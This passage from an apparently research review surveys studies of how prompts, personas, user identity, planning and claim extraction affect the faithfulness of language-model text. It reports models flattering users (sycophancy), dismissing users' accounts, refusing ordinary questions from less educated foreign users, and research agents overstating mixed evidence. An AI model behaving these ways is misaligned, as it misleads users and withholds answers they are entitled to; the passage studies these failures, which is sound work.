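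With an ordinary system prompt, the eight models were sycophantic in 26.2% to 64.4% of the 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy. A prompt that put accuracy first reduced this rate for every model, from 64.4% to 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra. But validation failures rose for all eight models, and the rise was statistically significant for five. In the 110 scenarios that tested validation, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8% and Astra's from 0.9% to 15.5%.

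Some of these failures concern content as well as tone. An instruction to be accurate made the replies less accurate about the user. On average, the models ignored something relevant that the user had shared in 20% of the validation scenarios, up from 5%, and distorted or dismissed the user's account in 15%, up from 2%.

A third prompt asked for firmness on the facts and proportionate warmth. On the four models that received it, sycophancy fell by roughly half or more, and no model had more than two validation failures in 110 scenarios. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned this prompt against their own scoring rules, so it would probably do worse elsewhere. Even so, Gemini failed on sycophancy in 24.9% of scenarios. Careful wording can avoid most of the drawbacks of an accuracy prompt, but the model still has to get the facts and the tone right at once.

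### Personas

A persona combines a tone with a character and often an occupation. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) wrote 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and assigned each to 13 small open models. Each model rated the personas on a standard personality questionnaire and then, in character, responded to 4,950 opinions from users who wanted agreement. In nine of the models, personas rated more agreeable agreed with the user more often, with correlations as high as 0.87.

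In the same nine models, however, the average persona agreed less than the generic assistant did. Llama 3.1 8B's agreement score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.36 without a persona and averaged 0.05 with one. The default assistant therefore isn't a neutral starting point, and a persona can make a model less flattering as well as more. The prompts asked for opinions and a keyword search scored the answers, so the results concern the stance a model takes and provide little evidence about factual errors.

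### Information about the user

Emotion in a prompt can also change the content of an answer, even when the user hasn't asked for a style. Shi and colleagues added sentences expressing sadness, anger, happiness or desperation to ordinary questions. Llama 8B, without any warmth training, scored 29% on medical reasoning with these sentences and 43% without them. It sometimes referred the user to crisis support without answering the question.

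Remembering a user's earlier conversations can also make a chatbot's factual answers less accurate. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave three models of 7B to 14B parameters factual questions along with a user's chat history, supplied in four different ways. Accuracy was between 8.8% and 40.4%. When they detected that the history was likely to distort an answer and cancelled its effect inside the model, accuracy rose to between 75% and 86% in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and history method. They varied the amount of history for only one method, and there accuracy was lower with more history.

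Sun and colleagues made this test deliberately hard. They chose questions that resembled each user's past conversations but could not be answered from them, and their prompts asked for an answer based on the chat history. A model that followed this instruction literally would answer incorrectly. The low scores therefore do not show how often memory misleads a chatbot in everyday use.

The same study included a simulated classroom, in which small models learned facts from larger ones and then took a test. Learners whose teacher had access to a user's history did 10.5% worse on average. This could be due to either the history or the teachers' instructions, since the ordinary teacher was told to explain in detail, step by step, as if to a beginner, while the personalised one was told to answer concisely from the chat history.

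A short description of the user can change a model's answers. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed a short biography before multiple-choice questions. Claude 3 Opus answered 95.6% of a set of science questions correctly without a biography, 94.8% when the biography described a highly educated Iranian, 91.7% for a less educated American, and 69.3% for an Iranian with little education. The two Iranian biographies used very similar language and listed the same hobbies.

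Part of the loss came from refusals, which lowered the score just as wrong answers did. Claude declined 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. For instance, it would not tell a Russian villager what type of bomb releases an unusually large share of its energy as heat, but it answered "nuclear" when the question came without a biography. In the same comparison of education levels, however, GPT-4 showed no significant differences, and Llama 3 8B did better on TruthfulQA with the less educated Iranian's biography than with none. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results.

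A model may answer different groups of users differently even if they don't describe themselves. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) placed real people's earlier chatbot conversations before questions such as whether a symptom needs medical attention. They compared the answers that Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B gave to different groups. In some subject areas, the answers differed significantly between Black and white users, or between women and men, on more than half of the questions.

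That figure counts any statistically detectable shift, and with about 8,000 conversations even small shifts are detectable. For the medical and legal topics, Kearney and colleagues also selected the questions on which each model was least certain. People in different groups may have discussed different topics in the earlier conversations, which could explain some of the differences.

A newer test of stated traits found smaller gaps than the biography test. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a single line to the prompt that identified the user as, for example, a teenager, a Hindu or someone with a PhD. Across 18 such identities, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on TruthfulQA varied by up to 3.8%. The gaps could be smaller because the models were newer or because the descriptions were much briefer. The study did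 not include Claude.

Zhang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell true answers from false ones using the model's internal activations. The classifiers were right 86–87% of the time whichever identity the prompt contained. The researchers conclude that the identity leaves the model's knowledge intact and affects only which answer it gives. A classifier's success doesn't prove that the model could have stated the right answer, but the result fits the idea that the error arises when the model puts its knowledge into words.

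Their remedy is a commit-then-render design, which removes any identity that is irrelevant to the question, answers the neutral version, and then optionally adapts the presentation to the user. If a check finds that adapting the answer changed its meaning, the user gets the neutral answer instead. Across four sets of questions, the differences between identities fell by 77% on average, measured on the neutral answers before any restyling. A large reduction is expected at that stage because every user's question reads almost the same once the identity is removed.

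## Does planning before writing make the text more faithful?

A plan commits the model to less than a finished neutral answer does, because it lists what the text should cover, usually in order, without writing the sentences. The plan "benefit, then harm, then limits" would fit any figures from the drug trial. A plan that includes "serious bleeding: 1% without the drug, 2% with it" rules out most wrong sentences.

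Some systems give the writing model only the plan, while others also give it the source. A person or program checks coverage by looking for each planned item in the text, but this can't reveal mistakes in the plan.

### Ordered facts

The strictest plans come from data-to-text generation. *Step-by-Step* (Moryossef, Goldberg and Dagan, 2019) used the WebNLG challenge, whose inputs have up to seven facts, such as "John, birthplace, London" and "John, employer, IBM". A plan fixes how the facts divide into sentences, their order, and the direction in which each is stated ("John works for IBM" or "IBM employs John"). Even the two facts about John allow 12 plans. An ordinary program listed the possible plans, each containing every fact exactly once, and chose the one that best matched the patterns in human texts. A neural translation model then turned the plan into English one sentence at a time,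 without access to the original input.

The comparison system was a strong neural network that wrote directly from the facts. Moryossef checked how both systems expressed the same 440 facts, without knowing which system had written each text. The planned texts expressed 417 facts correctly, omitted 6 and worded 17 wrongly, while the direct texts expressed 360 correctly, omitted 41 and worded 39 wrongly. The planned texts repeated or invented 3 facts, compared with 29 in the direct texts. The two systems had similar BLEU scores, which measure how many phrases a text shares with reference texts (47.4 for the planned texts and 46.5 for the direct ones), and readers found them about equally fluent.

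Some of this gain may come from writing one sentence at a time, which gives the model less to keep track of. The task also suits planning unusually well. As *Improving Quality and Efficiency in Plan-based Neural Data-to-Text Generation* (2019) explains, the text has to express all the input facts and nothing else, so a program can guarantee that the plan is complete. That guarantee isn't possible for a plan drawn from a long report.

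In *Neural data-to-text generation*, Castro Ferreira, van der Lee and colleagues used neural networks for the planning steps too. They built a pipeline and a one-pass system using GRUs, then built both again using Transformers. Two of the researchers then inspected the texts that the systems generated from 75 sets of facts.

| System | Plans with every fact | Texts with every fact | Texts with added facts |
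|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, pipeline | 73% | 67% | 1% |
| GRU, one pass | – | 47% | 41% |
| Transformer, pipeline | 69% | 68% | 8% |
| Transformer, one pass | – | 39% | 53% |
| Pipeline using the most frequent patterns | 100% | 75% | 1% |
| Hand-written rules | – | 91% | 0% |

The neural pipelines added far fewer facts, but their planning step introduced errors, and more than a quarter of their plans left out a fact. A crude pipeline that copied the most frequent patterns from the training data left out none while planning, and more of its final texts were complete.

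One input described Ace Wilder, a Swedish singer and songwriter born in 1982. The one-pass Transformer generated "Test pilot Elliot See was born in Dallas and died in St. Louis." The Transformer pipeline generated that Ace Wilder "(born in Sweden) was Songwriter", which is clumsy and incomplete but contains no invented facts.

Crowdworkers also rated how clearly each text expressed the data, from 1 to 7. The GRU pipeline beat the one-pass GRU by 5.21 to 4.47, but the Transformer pipeline's lead of 4.87 to 4.70 was not statistically significant. The pipelines also had an advantage in training, because they learned from reference answers for each intermediate step and the one-pass systems did not.

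A looser plan gives less protection against factual errors. In *Sentence-Level Content Planning and Style Specification for Neural Text Generation*, Hua and Wang (2019) trained a planner to choose keyphrases and a style for each sentence, and a second network to write the sentence. The system's BLEU score was 33.8 on introductions to ordinary Wikipedia articles and 31.2 on Simple Wikipedia, compared with 22.6 and 22.0 for a direct system. Hua and Wang didn't measure faithfulness directly. Three readers rated correctness, but they compared planned texts with and without the choice of style, so we can't tell from their ratings whether planning helped. One sample describes Moon Jae-in, who became president of South Korea in 2017, as president "from 2012 to 2017 and again from 2014 to 2017". A list of keyphrases can include his name, his office and some dates without recording how they are related.

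By design, Hua and Wang's planner also chose different content for the two encyclopedias. The human-written introductions used an average of 16 of the available keyphrases in the ordinary version and 11 in the simple one. So a separate planning step doesn't by itself give two audiences the same facts.

### Questions and answers as a plan

Summaries start from documents, which contain no ready-made list of facts. *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint* (Narayan, Maynez and colleagues, 2022) used plans called blueprints, which consist of question-and-answer pairs like those in question-based measures of faithfulness. The question ties a number like "2%" to a particular claim, which a keyphrase does not do.

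Narayan and colleagues needed a blueprint for every human-written summary in their training data. A model generated questions whose answers were the names and noun phrases in each summary. Filters then removed inconsistent question-answer pairs and kept at most one for each small claim. Because every answer is a name or noun phrase, blueprints tend to miss hedges, as question-based measures do.

They trained the same model, LongT5 with 3 billion parameters, to summarise with and without blueprints. One version wrote the whole blueprint and then the summary. A second wrote a plan containing only the answers, then the summary. A third planned and wrote one sentence at a time. These three produced plan and text in one continuous output, while a fourth planned and wrote in two separate stages. In every version, the writer could see the source. They measured faithfulness as the percentage of summary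 sentences that a separate model judged to be entailed by the source.

| Design | Answers from web pages | Wikipedia introductions | TV episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 82.5 | 56.1 | 8.4 |
| Whole blueprint first | 83.6 | 60.6 | 8.5 |
| Answers only | 83.4 | 52.1 | 9.6 |
| Sentence by sentence | 84.8 | 64.4 | 20.8 |
| Sentence by sentence, with checked plans | 85.5 | 66.6 | 24.1 |
| Two separate stages | 61.4 | 49.7 | 1.2 |

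Planning sentence by sentence helped on all three tasks, though by only about two points on the web answers. The gain on TV episodes was much larger, but roughly four in five sentences still failed the test. The LongT5 model accepted only 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), and the transcripts averaged about 8,000 words, so its input probably left out the end of many episodes.

The two-stage version, which is the closest to a strict commit-then-render design, did worst. Narayan and colleagues attribute this to the first stage, which produced poor blueprints when it had to learn planning separately from writing. If they are right, the result is evidence against separation with a weak planner, and a much better planner might reverse it.

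Checking the plans gave more encouraging results. Before the model wrote the summary, a program deleted every question in the plan that could not be answered from the source. This raised the entailment scores on all three tasks but slightly reduced overlap with the human summaries. The check works only because the model writes the plan out as text before it writes the summary.

Trained annotators also compared the summaries with their blueprints. With sentence-by-sentence planning, the web answers omitted 5% of the planned pairs, the Wikipedia introductions 3% and the TV summaries 12%. The text contradicted another 2.5–2.9% of the pairs. When the plan contained only answers, the TV summaries omitted 63% of the pairs.

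However, people did not always prefer the most faithful texts. For the web answers, annotators judged each summary on its fluency and on how well it covered the content of a human-written one. They picked the unplanned version as best 49% of the time and the sentence-by-sentence version 30%. From these preferences alone, one would have concluded that planning did harm.

Some later evidence comes from writing for non-specialists. *Explanatory Summarization with Discourse-Driven Planning* (2025) plans the explanations in lay summaries as questions, and the planned versions were the most consistent on every dataset and metric. *What Is That Talk About?* (2025), which studies summaries of scientific talks, reports that limits on readability and length made invented claims worse, and that a model with an explicit plan was less prone to them. That second finding rests on a case study of a few outputs,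 so it is suggestive at best.

### Outlines revised before drafting

An outline for a long text usually describes what each part should contain. Some systems criticise and revise the outline before writing the text. Lewenberg, Sheftel and Karov (2025), in *Plan Before You Write*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro write stories in 13 steps. In early steps, the model plans the main character's desires, a plot twist and a climax. In others, it looks for improbable events, inconsistencies and redundant details, and suggests repairs. In the last step, it writes the story from the finished plan.

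An automatic rater answered 42 yes-or-no questions about each story's narrative structure. Stories written without a plan scored 21.6%, those with a short plan scored 38.2%, and those with the full plan scored 54.0%. Human raters preferred the planned story in 68.5% of 35 responses and the unplanned one in 22.9%.

The automatic scores may exaggerate the gain from planning, because Lewenberg and colleagues chose the questions that best separated human-written stories from dull ones by a model that did not plan, then used them to score new stories by such a model. The human preferences are better evidence, although the sample is small and writing the planned stories took many more model calls.

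Both measures assess quality, not faithfulness to the request or the plan. Raters found some of the planned stories less plausible, despite the steps meant to prevent that. In one sample, the request was for a story about a woman who struggles to leave her arrogant partner. In the plan, he has secretly been funding a trust for her bakery, and the story ends in triumph at the bakery's grand opening. A novelist may welcome such additions, but the same process applied to the drug trial would produce invented findings.

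*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues, 2026) also doesn't establish whether planning makes the text more faithful. Zierstek and colleagues turned about 6,000 public-domain books into nested summaries of scenes, chapters and whole plots. They then trained a model to work in the other direction, from a prompt to increasingly detailed plans and finally to the book. The plans keep each chapter's events separate from a description of its prose style, which leaves out names and plot details. The model beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on evaluations of writing quality, but Zierstek and colleagues list following the plan more closely as future work.

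In *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs*, Song (2026) had DeepSeek V4 Flash outline existing texts using seven methods and write new texts from the outlines, then scored the outlines and the new texts separately. The four methods with structured planning produced outlines that scored 4.1 to 4.4 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original, compared with 3.4 to 3.6 for the three simpler methods. Yet the simplest method, a single call with no intermediate steps, ranked first of the seven on one overall measure of the finished texts and second on another. Across the methods, the outlines' faithfulness correlated at only about 0.5 with the texts' relevance and coherence. The evidence is thin, because Song scored texts based on only six originals, the same model wrote and judged everything, and two of the planning methods ran with important parts switched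 off. But it does suggest that the finished text needs checking even when its outline scores well.

Systems that write factual reports add controls aimed directly at faithfulness. *DeepSurvey* (2026), which generates surveys of research papers, refines an outline and assigns specific papers to each section. The writer works only from notes and analyses of those papers. After every paragraph, the system checks the citations against the assigned papers and tries again if it finds an error.

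### When the plan is wrong

A plan can improve faithfulness only if it is more accurate than the text the model would have written without it. In *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts*, Grenander, Varia and colleagues (2025) used Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) to summarize short stories and TV transcripts with three kinds of plan: question-and-answer blueprints, lists of main events, and a combination of the two. None significantly improved the summaries' quality or faithfulness. When they read the summaries of five stories, they found that the summaries mostly followed their plans, but the plans contained invented events as often as the summaries did.

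This fits the earlier blueprint results better than it first appears, because Grenander and colleagues tested models that produced the whole plan first or learned planning and summarising as separate tasks. In Narayan and colleagues' work, similar models gained almost nothing on TV episodes, and nearly all the improvement came from planning sentence by sentence.

Better plans did help. When Grenander and colleagues replaced the small model's plans with plans by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, coverage of the main events rose by 10% and faithfulness by 6%. Sonnet wrote these plans from human-written summaries, so they were unusually good, and a system given only a new story might not match them. *Text-Blueprint* (2023) describes a web application where users can edit a plan's questions and answers themselves to make a summary more faithful or relevant.

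A correct plan doesn't guarantee a correct text. Moryossef and colleagues' model for writing text from plans included all the planned names and values in 98.9% of sentences on subjects in its training data, but in only 66.7% on other subjects. Their automatic check looked only for these names and values and their order, so it would pass "IBM sued John" for the plan "IBM employs John". The text may therefore have departed from the plan more often than the check detected.

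The opposite problem arises when the writer follows the plan too closely. According to *Planning Beyond Text* (2026), errors in the early steps of outline-based systems often spread to later ones, and a rigid outline makes complex revisions difficult. *WebWeaver* (2025) similarly criticizes research systems that write an outline before gathering evidence, because this can permanently limit what the report covers. Its planner alternates between searching and revising the outline, and attaches the relevant evidence to each section. *ScaffoldAgent* (2026) extends this loop to drafting, because writing a report can expose gaps in the outline.

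When a model writes versions of a text for several audiences from a shared plan, it has to correct errors in the plan itself. If the plan for the drug trial reverses the bleeding figures and the model corrects them only in the doctor's version, the patient still reads that the drug reduces bleeding. It is safer for the model to stop, correct the plan against the source and write both versions again. This is more complicated than a one-way pipeline, but it keeps both versions based on the same facts.

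### Is the written plan the one the model uses?

A model can plan without writing anything down. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examined the internal activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the first word of the second line, its activations already represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit". It then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to that word. The chosen word therefore shaped the words before it, which is stronger evidence of planning than being able to predict an answer's length in advance.

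The experiment shows that a written plan isn't necessarily the only plan a model follows. A model could write a tidy outline and then base the text on something else, especially if it can still see the source. But a rhyme is much less to plan than the content of a report, so the experiment doesn't show that models settle all their claims before they start writing.

A model can also produce text that looks planned without writing a plan. Lewenberg and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro on 500 stories from their 13-step process, without showing it the plans. The fine-tuned model scored 45.7% when writing directly, which was higher than the original model's score with a short plan. It may have learned to plan internally, or just learned what such stories look like.

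The best evidence that models use their written plans comes from experiments that change the plans. Narayan and colleagues removed questions from a plan about Hinduism, and the model produced a shorter answer that left out the corresponding facts. When Grenander and colleagues inserted better plans, the model's summaries improved, which could hardly happen if it ignored the plans.

A harder test would make the plan disagree with the source. The experimenter could change the bleeding rate in the plan from 2% to 3%, leave the trial report unchanged, and see which figure appears in the text. If it is 3%, the plan controls the content, even where the plan is wrong. If it is 2%, the model has used the source instead, so the reader gets the correct figure, but checking the plan is not enough to verify the text.

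## What is gained and lost when facts are extracted first and worded afterwards?

A plan can mention serious bleeding without giving the figures, which leaves the writing model to find them in the source. A system that extracts the facts first fixes the figures, and every other claim the text may make, before writing begins, so the writing model only has to word them.

### Building the record

Suppose the relevant passage of the drug-trial report reads:

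> We followed 20,000 adults over 65 and gave half of them the drug. We excluded people with kidney disease and stopped after one year. Strokes fell from 4% to 3%, but serious bleeding rose from 1% to 2%, mostly in people who also took aspirin.

After selecting this passage, the system splits it into atomic claims, such as "Strokes fell from 4% to 3%". This claim doesn't specify the drug or the people, and a reader could think strokes became rarer over time. So the system rewrites it to make sense on its own: "The yearly stroke rate was 3% with the drug and 4% without it."

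*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a careful version of this procedure called Claimify. It removes opinions and other uncheckable material, looks for ambiguity, and only then splits each sentence into claims. If the surrounding text doesn't settle an ambiguity, Claimify extracts nothing from that sentence. It puts inferred context in square brackets so that readers can tell it apart from what the sentence stated.

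Finally, the system stores each claim with its conditions and source:

| Claim | Conditions | Links | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The trial followed 20,000 adults and gave half of them the drug | Over 65 | – | Sentence 1 |
| 2. The yearly stroke rate was 3% with the drug and 4% without it | Over 65, no kidney disease, one year | Contrasts with 3 | Sentences 1–3 |
| 3. The yearly rate of serious bleeding was 2% with the drug and 1% without it | Over 65, no kidney disease, one year | Contrasts with 2 | Sentences 1–3 |
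| 4. The trial excluded people with kidney disease | – | Limits 2 and 3 | Sentence 2 |
| 5. The trial ended after one year | – | Limits 2 and 3 | Sentence 2 |

The conditions are now recorded with the figures, so a renderer that uses only claim 2 still receives the kidney exclusion. However, the record no longer includes the aspirin, although it looks complete.

Real systems use similar formats. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) stores each claim as a subject, a relation and an object, with separate qualifiers for details such as time, place or cause. A checker can then reject a wrong year without rejecting the whole claim. *TRUST Agents* (2026) adds a logical formula that connects the claims, along with a list of causal links between them. *PaperTrail* (2026) extracts claims from every paragraph of a scientific paper in advance and keeps them in a database for checking later answers.

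### What extraction loses

Good extractors rarely invent claims, but they leave a lot out. Metropolitansky and Larson compared four methods on answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o both to extract the claims and to score them.

| Method | Claims the source supports | Checkable details covered |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% |
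| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% |

VeriScore missed almost half of the details, but it would rank highest if a reviewer checked only whether the source supports each claim. For about a fifth of Claimify's claims, adding the missing context changed either the fact-checking verdict or the evidence behind it. Extracting claims from messier sources is even harder. In *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026), a model's claims from tweets about a US election matched only 190 of 338 human-written claims, even counting partial matches.

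Conditions are especially easy to lose. In *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), four annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from chatbot answers. They found 12.7% incomplete. About half of those, or roughly one claim in 15 overall, omitted a condition. For example, one claim was that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more, but the original answer had said this would happen if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. Extraction also lost an average of 1.24 links of time, cause or condition per answer, while producing about 24.5 claims.

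When annotators filled in incomplete claims by hand, 24.9% of the claims received a different fact-checking verdict. Far fewer were judged supported and many more contradicted, so an incomplete claim can easily look truer than the statement it came from. Liu and colleagues then had three models flag incomplete claims and missing links for repair. This cut the share of incomplete claims from 56.7% to 22.5% on a set of answers chosen because such problems were common.

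Their count of lost links does not include contrast, such as the "but" between fewer strokes and more bleeding. Without that link, claims 2 and 3 are still correct, but the renderer has no instruction to keep them together. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* prompts the model to list causes, contrasts and negations before it splits a sentence. This should help if the record can store them.

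The format of the record matters most for complicated material. On long answers about subjects such as psychology and virology, one judge model rated 98.5% of TriQua's claims with qualifiers as supported by the source, compared with 97.0% of VeriScore's full sentences and 92.9% of bare triples (a subject, relation and object with no qualifiers). On biographies, all three formats scored above 99%. Full sentences carried context more reliably, but sometimes added context that was not in the source.

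Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also help catch errors, because checkers tend to miss one wrong part of a long sentence. In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026), a sentence about a gene variant had one error: it said the variant causes certain neurons to degenerate, when it actually delays this. A checker accepted the sentence until the system split off that claim.

A record drawn from many documents can also be wrong because a model may merge mixed findings into one confident claim. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They took the main conclusions from reports by seven research systems and searched the cited documents for evidence on both sides. A judge model then rated whether each conclusion was stronger or broader than the evidence. Across four sets of questions, it found material smoothing in 85–93%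 of conclusions by Gemini Deep Research, 45–54% of those by Claude Opus 5.5, and 23–32% of those by GPT Luna 5.6 and GPT Sol 5.6, though Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

These systems wrote reports rather than records, but an extraction step that merges findings could make the same mistake. Giving each finding its own entry seems safer, even when two findings conflict.

### The information limit

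A renderer that sees only the record can't recover what extraction lost. In the notation used earlier, where x is the question and source, c the committed content and y the final text, this is a case of a general result called the data processing inequality:

I(x; y) ≤ I(x; c)

Here *I* measures how much information one thing gives about another. For any given audience, the final text can't give more information about the trial report than the record does. The renderer might still write that aspirin increases the risk of bleeding, because it learned this in training. That would be true, but the reader wouldn't learn from it where most of the bleeding in this trial occurred.

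Losses at the two steps also multiply. If extraction keeps 95% of the claims in the source and rendering keeps 90% of those, the final text contains:

0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, or 85.5%

A one-pass system that kept 86% would do slightly better, and even a perfect renderer could not raise the two-step result above 95%. Conditions may also be lost more often than the average suggests. If extraction kept 85% of the conditions and rendering kept 75% of those, only about 64% would survive.

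Claims lost at rendering are easier to recover than claims lost at extraction, because a program can compare the text with the record and have the renderer add any that are missing. If this recovered half of the claims lost in rendering, the total would rise to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The comparison can't recover the 5% that never reached the record.

The obvious remedy is to show the renderer the source as well. *SAG* (Xu, Shu and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar framework, in which a large model expands a short summary into a neutral article and a small model rewrites the article in the style of a particular user's writing sample. GPT-4o checked 732 test articles for factual errors, which contradict the real world, and faithfulness errors, which contradict the input or another part of the article.

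| What the small model received with the style sample | Factual errors | Faithfulness errors |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 35.25% | 65.71% |
| Neutral article | 21.17% | 41.26% |
| Summary and neutral article | 14.34% | 34.02% |

The small model did worst when it had to expand the summary itself, probably because it invented details to fill the space. Adding the summary to the neutral article helped further, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the large model had lost information while writing the article. This fits the information limit, but the evidence is uncertain because the paper gives the same two error rates, 21.17% and 41.26%, for a 7B model that apparently did receive the summary. One of the entries may be a mistake.

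### Writing from selected passages

One drawback of showing the source to the model that writes the text is that it can use material that wasn't selected. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) had Gemini copy relevant spans from a set of documents, group them into planned sentences, and write the text from them. The spans then served as citations. However, Gemini saw the spans highlighted inside the documents when it wrote the text, so it could also read the surrounding material.

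Human raters compared the new method's output with that of ALCE, a one-pass method that cites whole documents. In question answering, the cited spans fully supported 94.4% of its sentences, compared with 87.6% for ALCE. When summarising several documents, the new method did worse, with 79.9% compared with 89.3% for ALCE. A whole document is more likely to support a sentence because it also contains the text around the selected span. Of the 109 sentences that were not fully supported, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as the selected span or the next one. The writing step had apparently added true details that the selection step had left out.

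*GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) restricts the writer more tightly. GPT-4o first writes a short program that specifies which source sentences to paraphrase, compress or combine. Each operation then works on the sentences named in the program, and those sentences automatically become the citations. On two sets of questions, a score for how well citations supported the text rose from about 54 with ALCE to 79 on one set and 83 on the other.

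The answers were somewhat less correct, though. On one set, the share of expected short answers they included fell from 42.3% to 41.0%. On the other, overlap with reference answers fell from 39.9 to 32.3. Some of this difference is probably harmless, because new wording lowers overlap and human raters found a smaller drop in correctness. *LAQuer* (2025) uses Attribute First as one of three ways to write a text before tracing parts of it back to the source.

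### Three kinds of renderer

Even with the same record, renderers differ in the mistakes they can make.

| Renderer | What it can add | What it can drop |
|---|---|---|
| Template | Only claims built into its fixed wording | Anything without a gap for it |
| Small style model | Details typical of its training texts, and miscopied names or figures | Claims that its training texts usually leave out |
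| Large language model | Background knowledge, explanations and causes | Conditions and unwelcome facts, especially in a short or friendly text |

A template's fixed wording can be wrong for some records, but its errors are predictable. "The drug cut strokes from __% to __%" works for this trial, but for a drug that increased strokes it would produce "cut strokes from 3% to 4%". Testing the template on a few unusual records can reveal that problem. A large language model's output needs checking every time, because the model may word the same record differently on each run.

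A small style model can make about as few errors as a large model if it is trained not to invent facts. Xu and colleagues had a large model correct a 7B model's errors, then trained the 7B model to prefer the corrected versions. When the 7B model restyled neutral articles written by GPT-4, 12.2% of the results contained factual errors and 30.6% contained faithfulness errors, compared with 11.8% and 32.1% when GPT-4 wrote the styled articles itself. When another large model, GLM-4, wrote the neutral articles, the rates fell to 3.8% and 11.1%. The choice of model for the content therefore affected error rates more than adding a small model for the style.

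These models are old by late 2026, and newer small models vary widely in how faithfully they follow a source. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to support their answers with exact quotes from medical guidelines. The quotes were acceptable in 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's citations, 99.1% of GPT-5 mini's and 100% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. Copying a quote is easier than restyling a text, so a model that fails at it is a poor candidate for putting extracted facts into words.

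### Checking the record before any wording exists

The main benefit of a record is that someone can correct it once, before anyone writes a doctor's or patient's version from it. Short source passages also make checking faster. With them, Slobodkin and colleagues' raters took 22 seconds instead of 47 to check a summary sentence against its citations, and 35 instead of 59 for an answer. The raters were checking finished text, but checking a record against short passages should save a similar amount of time.

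Programs can check for omissions too. *DecMetrics* (2025) merges the extracted claims and uses an entailment model to estimate whether together they support the original text. On the trial passage, this check could reveal that the claims leave out the aspirin. It would be less reliable at catching a dropped "may", because entailment models handle hedges poorly.

A source quote next to each claim is useful only if it covers the whole claim. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 222 synthetic questions about heart disease and diabetes. Claude Opus 5 supplied exact quotes for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1%. The highest rate of full support for any model was 78.3%, for GPT-5 mini. In one answer, Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, with a quote that gave the dose but not the week.

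Most of the missing support was in the guideline sections that Opus 5 had read. When another model searched those sections, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%. The claims were mostly sound, but the record would have been hard to check. A smaller group of errors is more worrying because a reviewer who only glanced at the quotes could miss them. Of Opus 5's 645 claims with exact quotes, 54 were stronger or broader than the quote or turned an association into a cause.

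A single sentence often refers to a person or condition that only an earlier sentence names, so longer quotes would preserve some of the missing context. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, had four models cite passages of 1 to 32 sentences. The best length was usually four to eight sentences. Compared with the shortest passages, it improved the citation score by a median of 40% and hardly changed whether the answers were correct. A record can store both the exact words, for quick checking, and the paragraph around them.

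None of this helps a reviewer who sees only the record, because the five claims contain no trace of the aspirin. The reviewer has to read the source as well, which takes most of the time the record was supposed to save. This is probably worthwhile for a short trial report with several audiences, since one careful reading protects every version. With hundreds of documents nobody will do it, and every version will have the same gaps. It may then be better to give the renderer the stored paragraphs as well as the claims, and to check the finished text for anything the renderer added.

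## Does answering first and rewriting afterwards protect the answer?

Two-pass generation doesn't require building a separate record of the content, because the model's first answer sets out what to say. With small open models, this usually gives better results than asking for everything at once. It is less clear whether the rewrite makes the same claims as the first answer, because the main experiments measured length or accuracy instead.

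### What small restrictions remove

The comma experiment by Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues shows the problem a second pass is supposed to solve. It covered 40 questions and eight restrictions, including a ban on bullet points. Model judges saw the restricted and unrestricted answers side by side and rated the restricted ones 14–48% lower for comprehensiveness. Ten people with scientific training, who didn't know what the experiment was testing, then rated 960 pairs from three of the seven models. They rated the restricted answers 17%, 27% and 47% lower for comprehensiveness, and 6–22% lower for correctness.

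The 49.8% average survival rate for claims probably overstates the loss. When Mistral 7B could not use bullet points, its answers were about 5% longer than its unrestricted answers and only 2.8% less comprehensive, yet they contained just 59% of the original claims. Across all eight restrictions, Mistral kept an average of 54% of the claims and Llama 3.1 8B kept 57%, both close to that figure, so ordinary variation might explain much of their loss. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 38%, which is harder to explain this way. The check covered eight questions per model.

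Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also tried four instructions that a company might plausibly use. The table shows the change in comprehensiveness.

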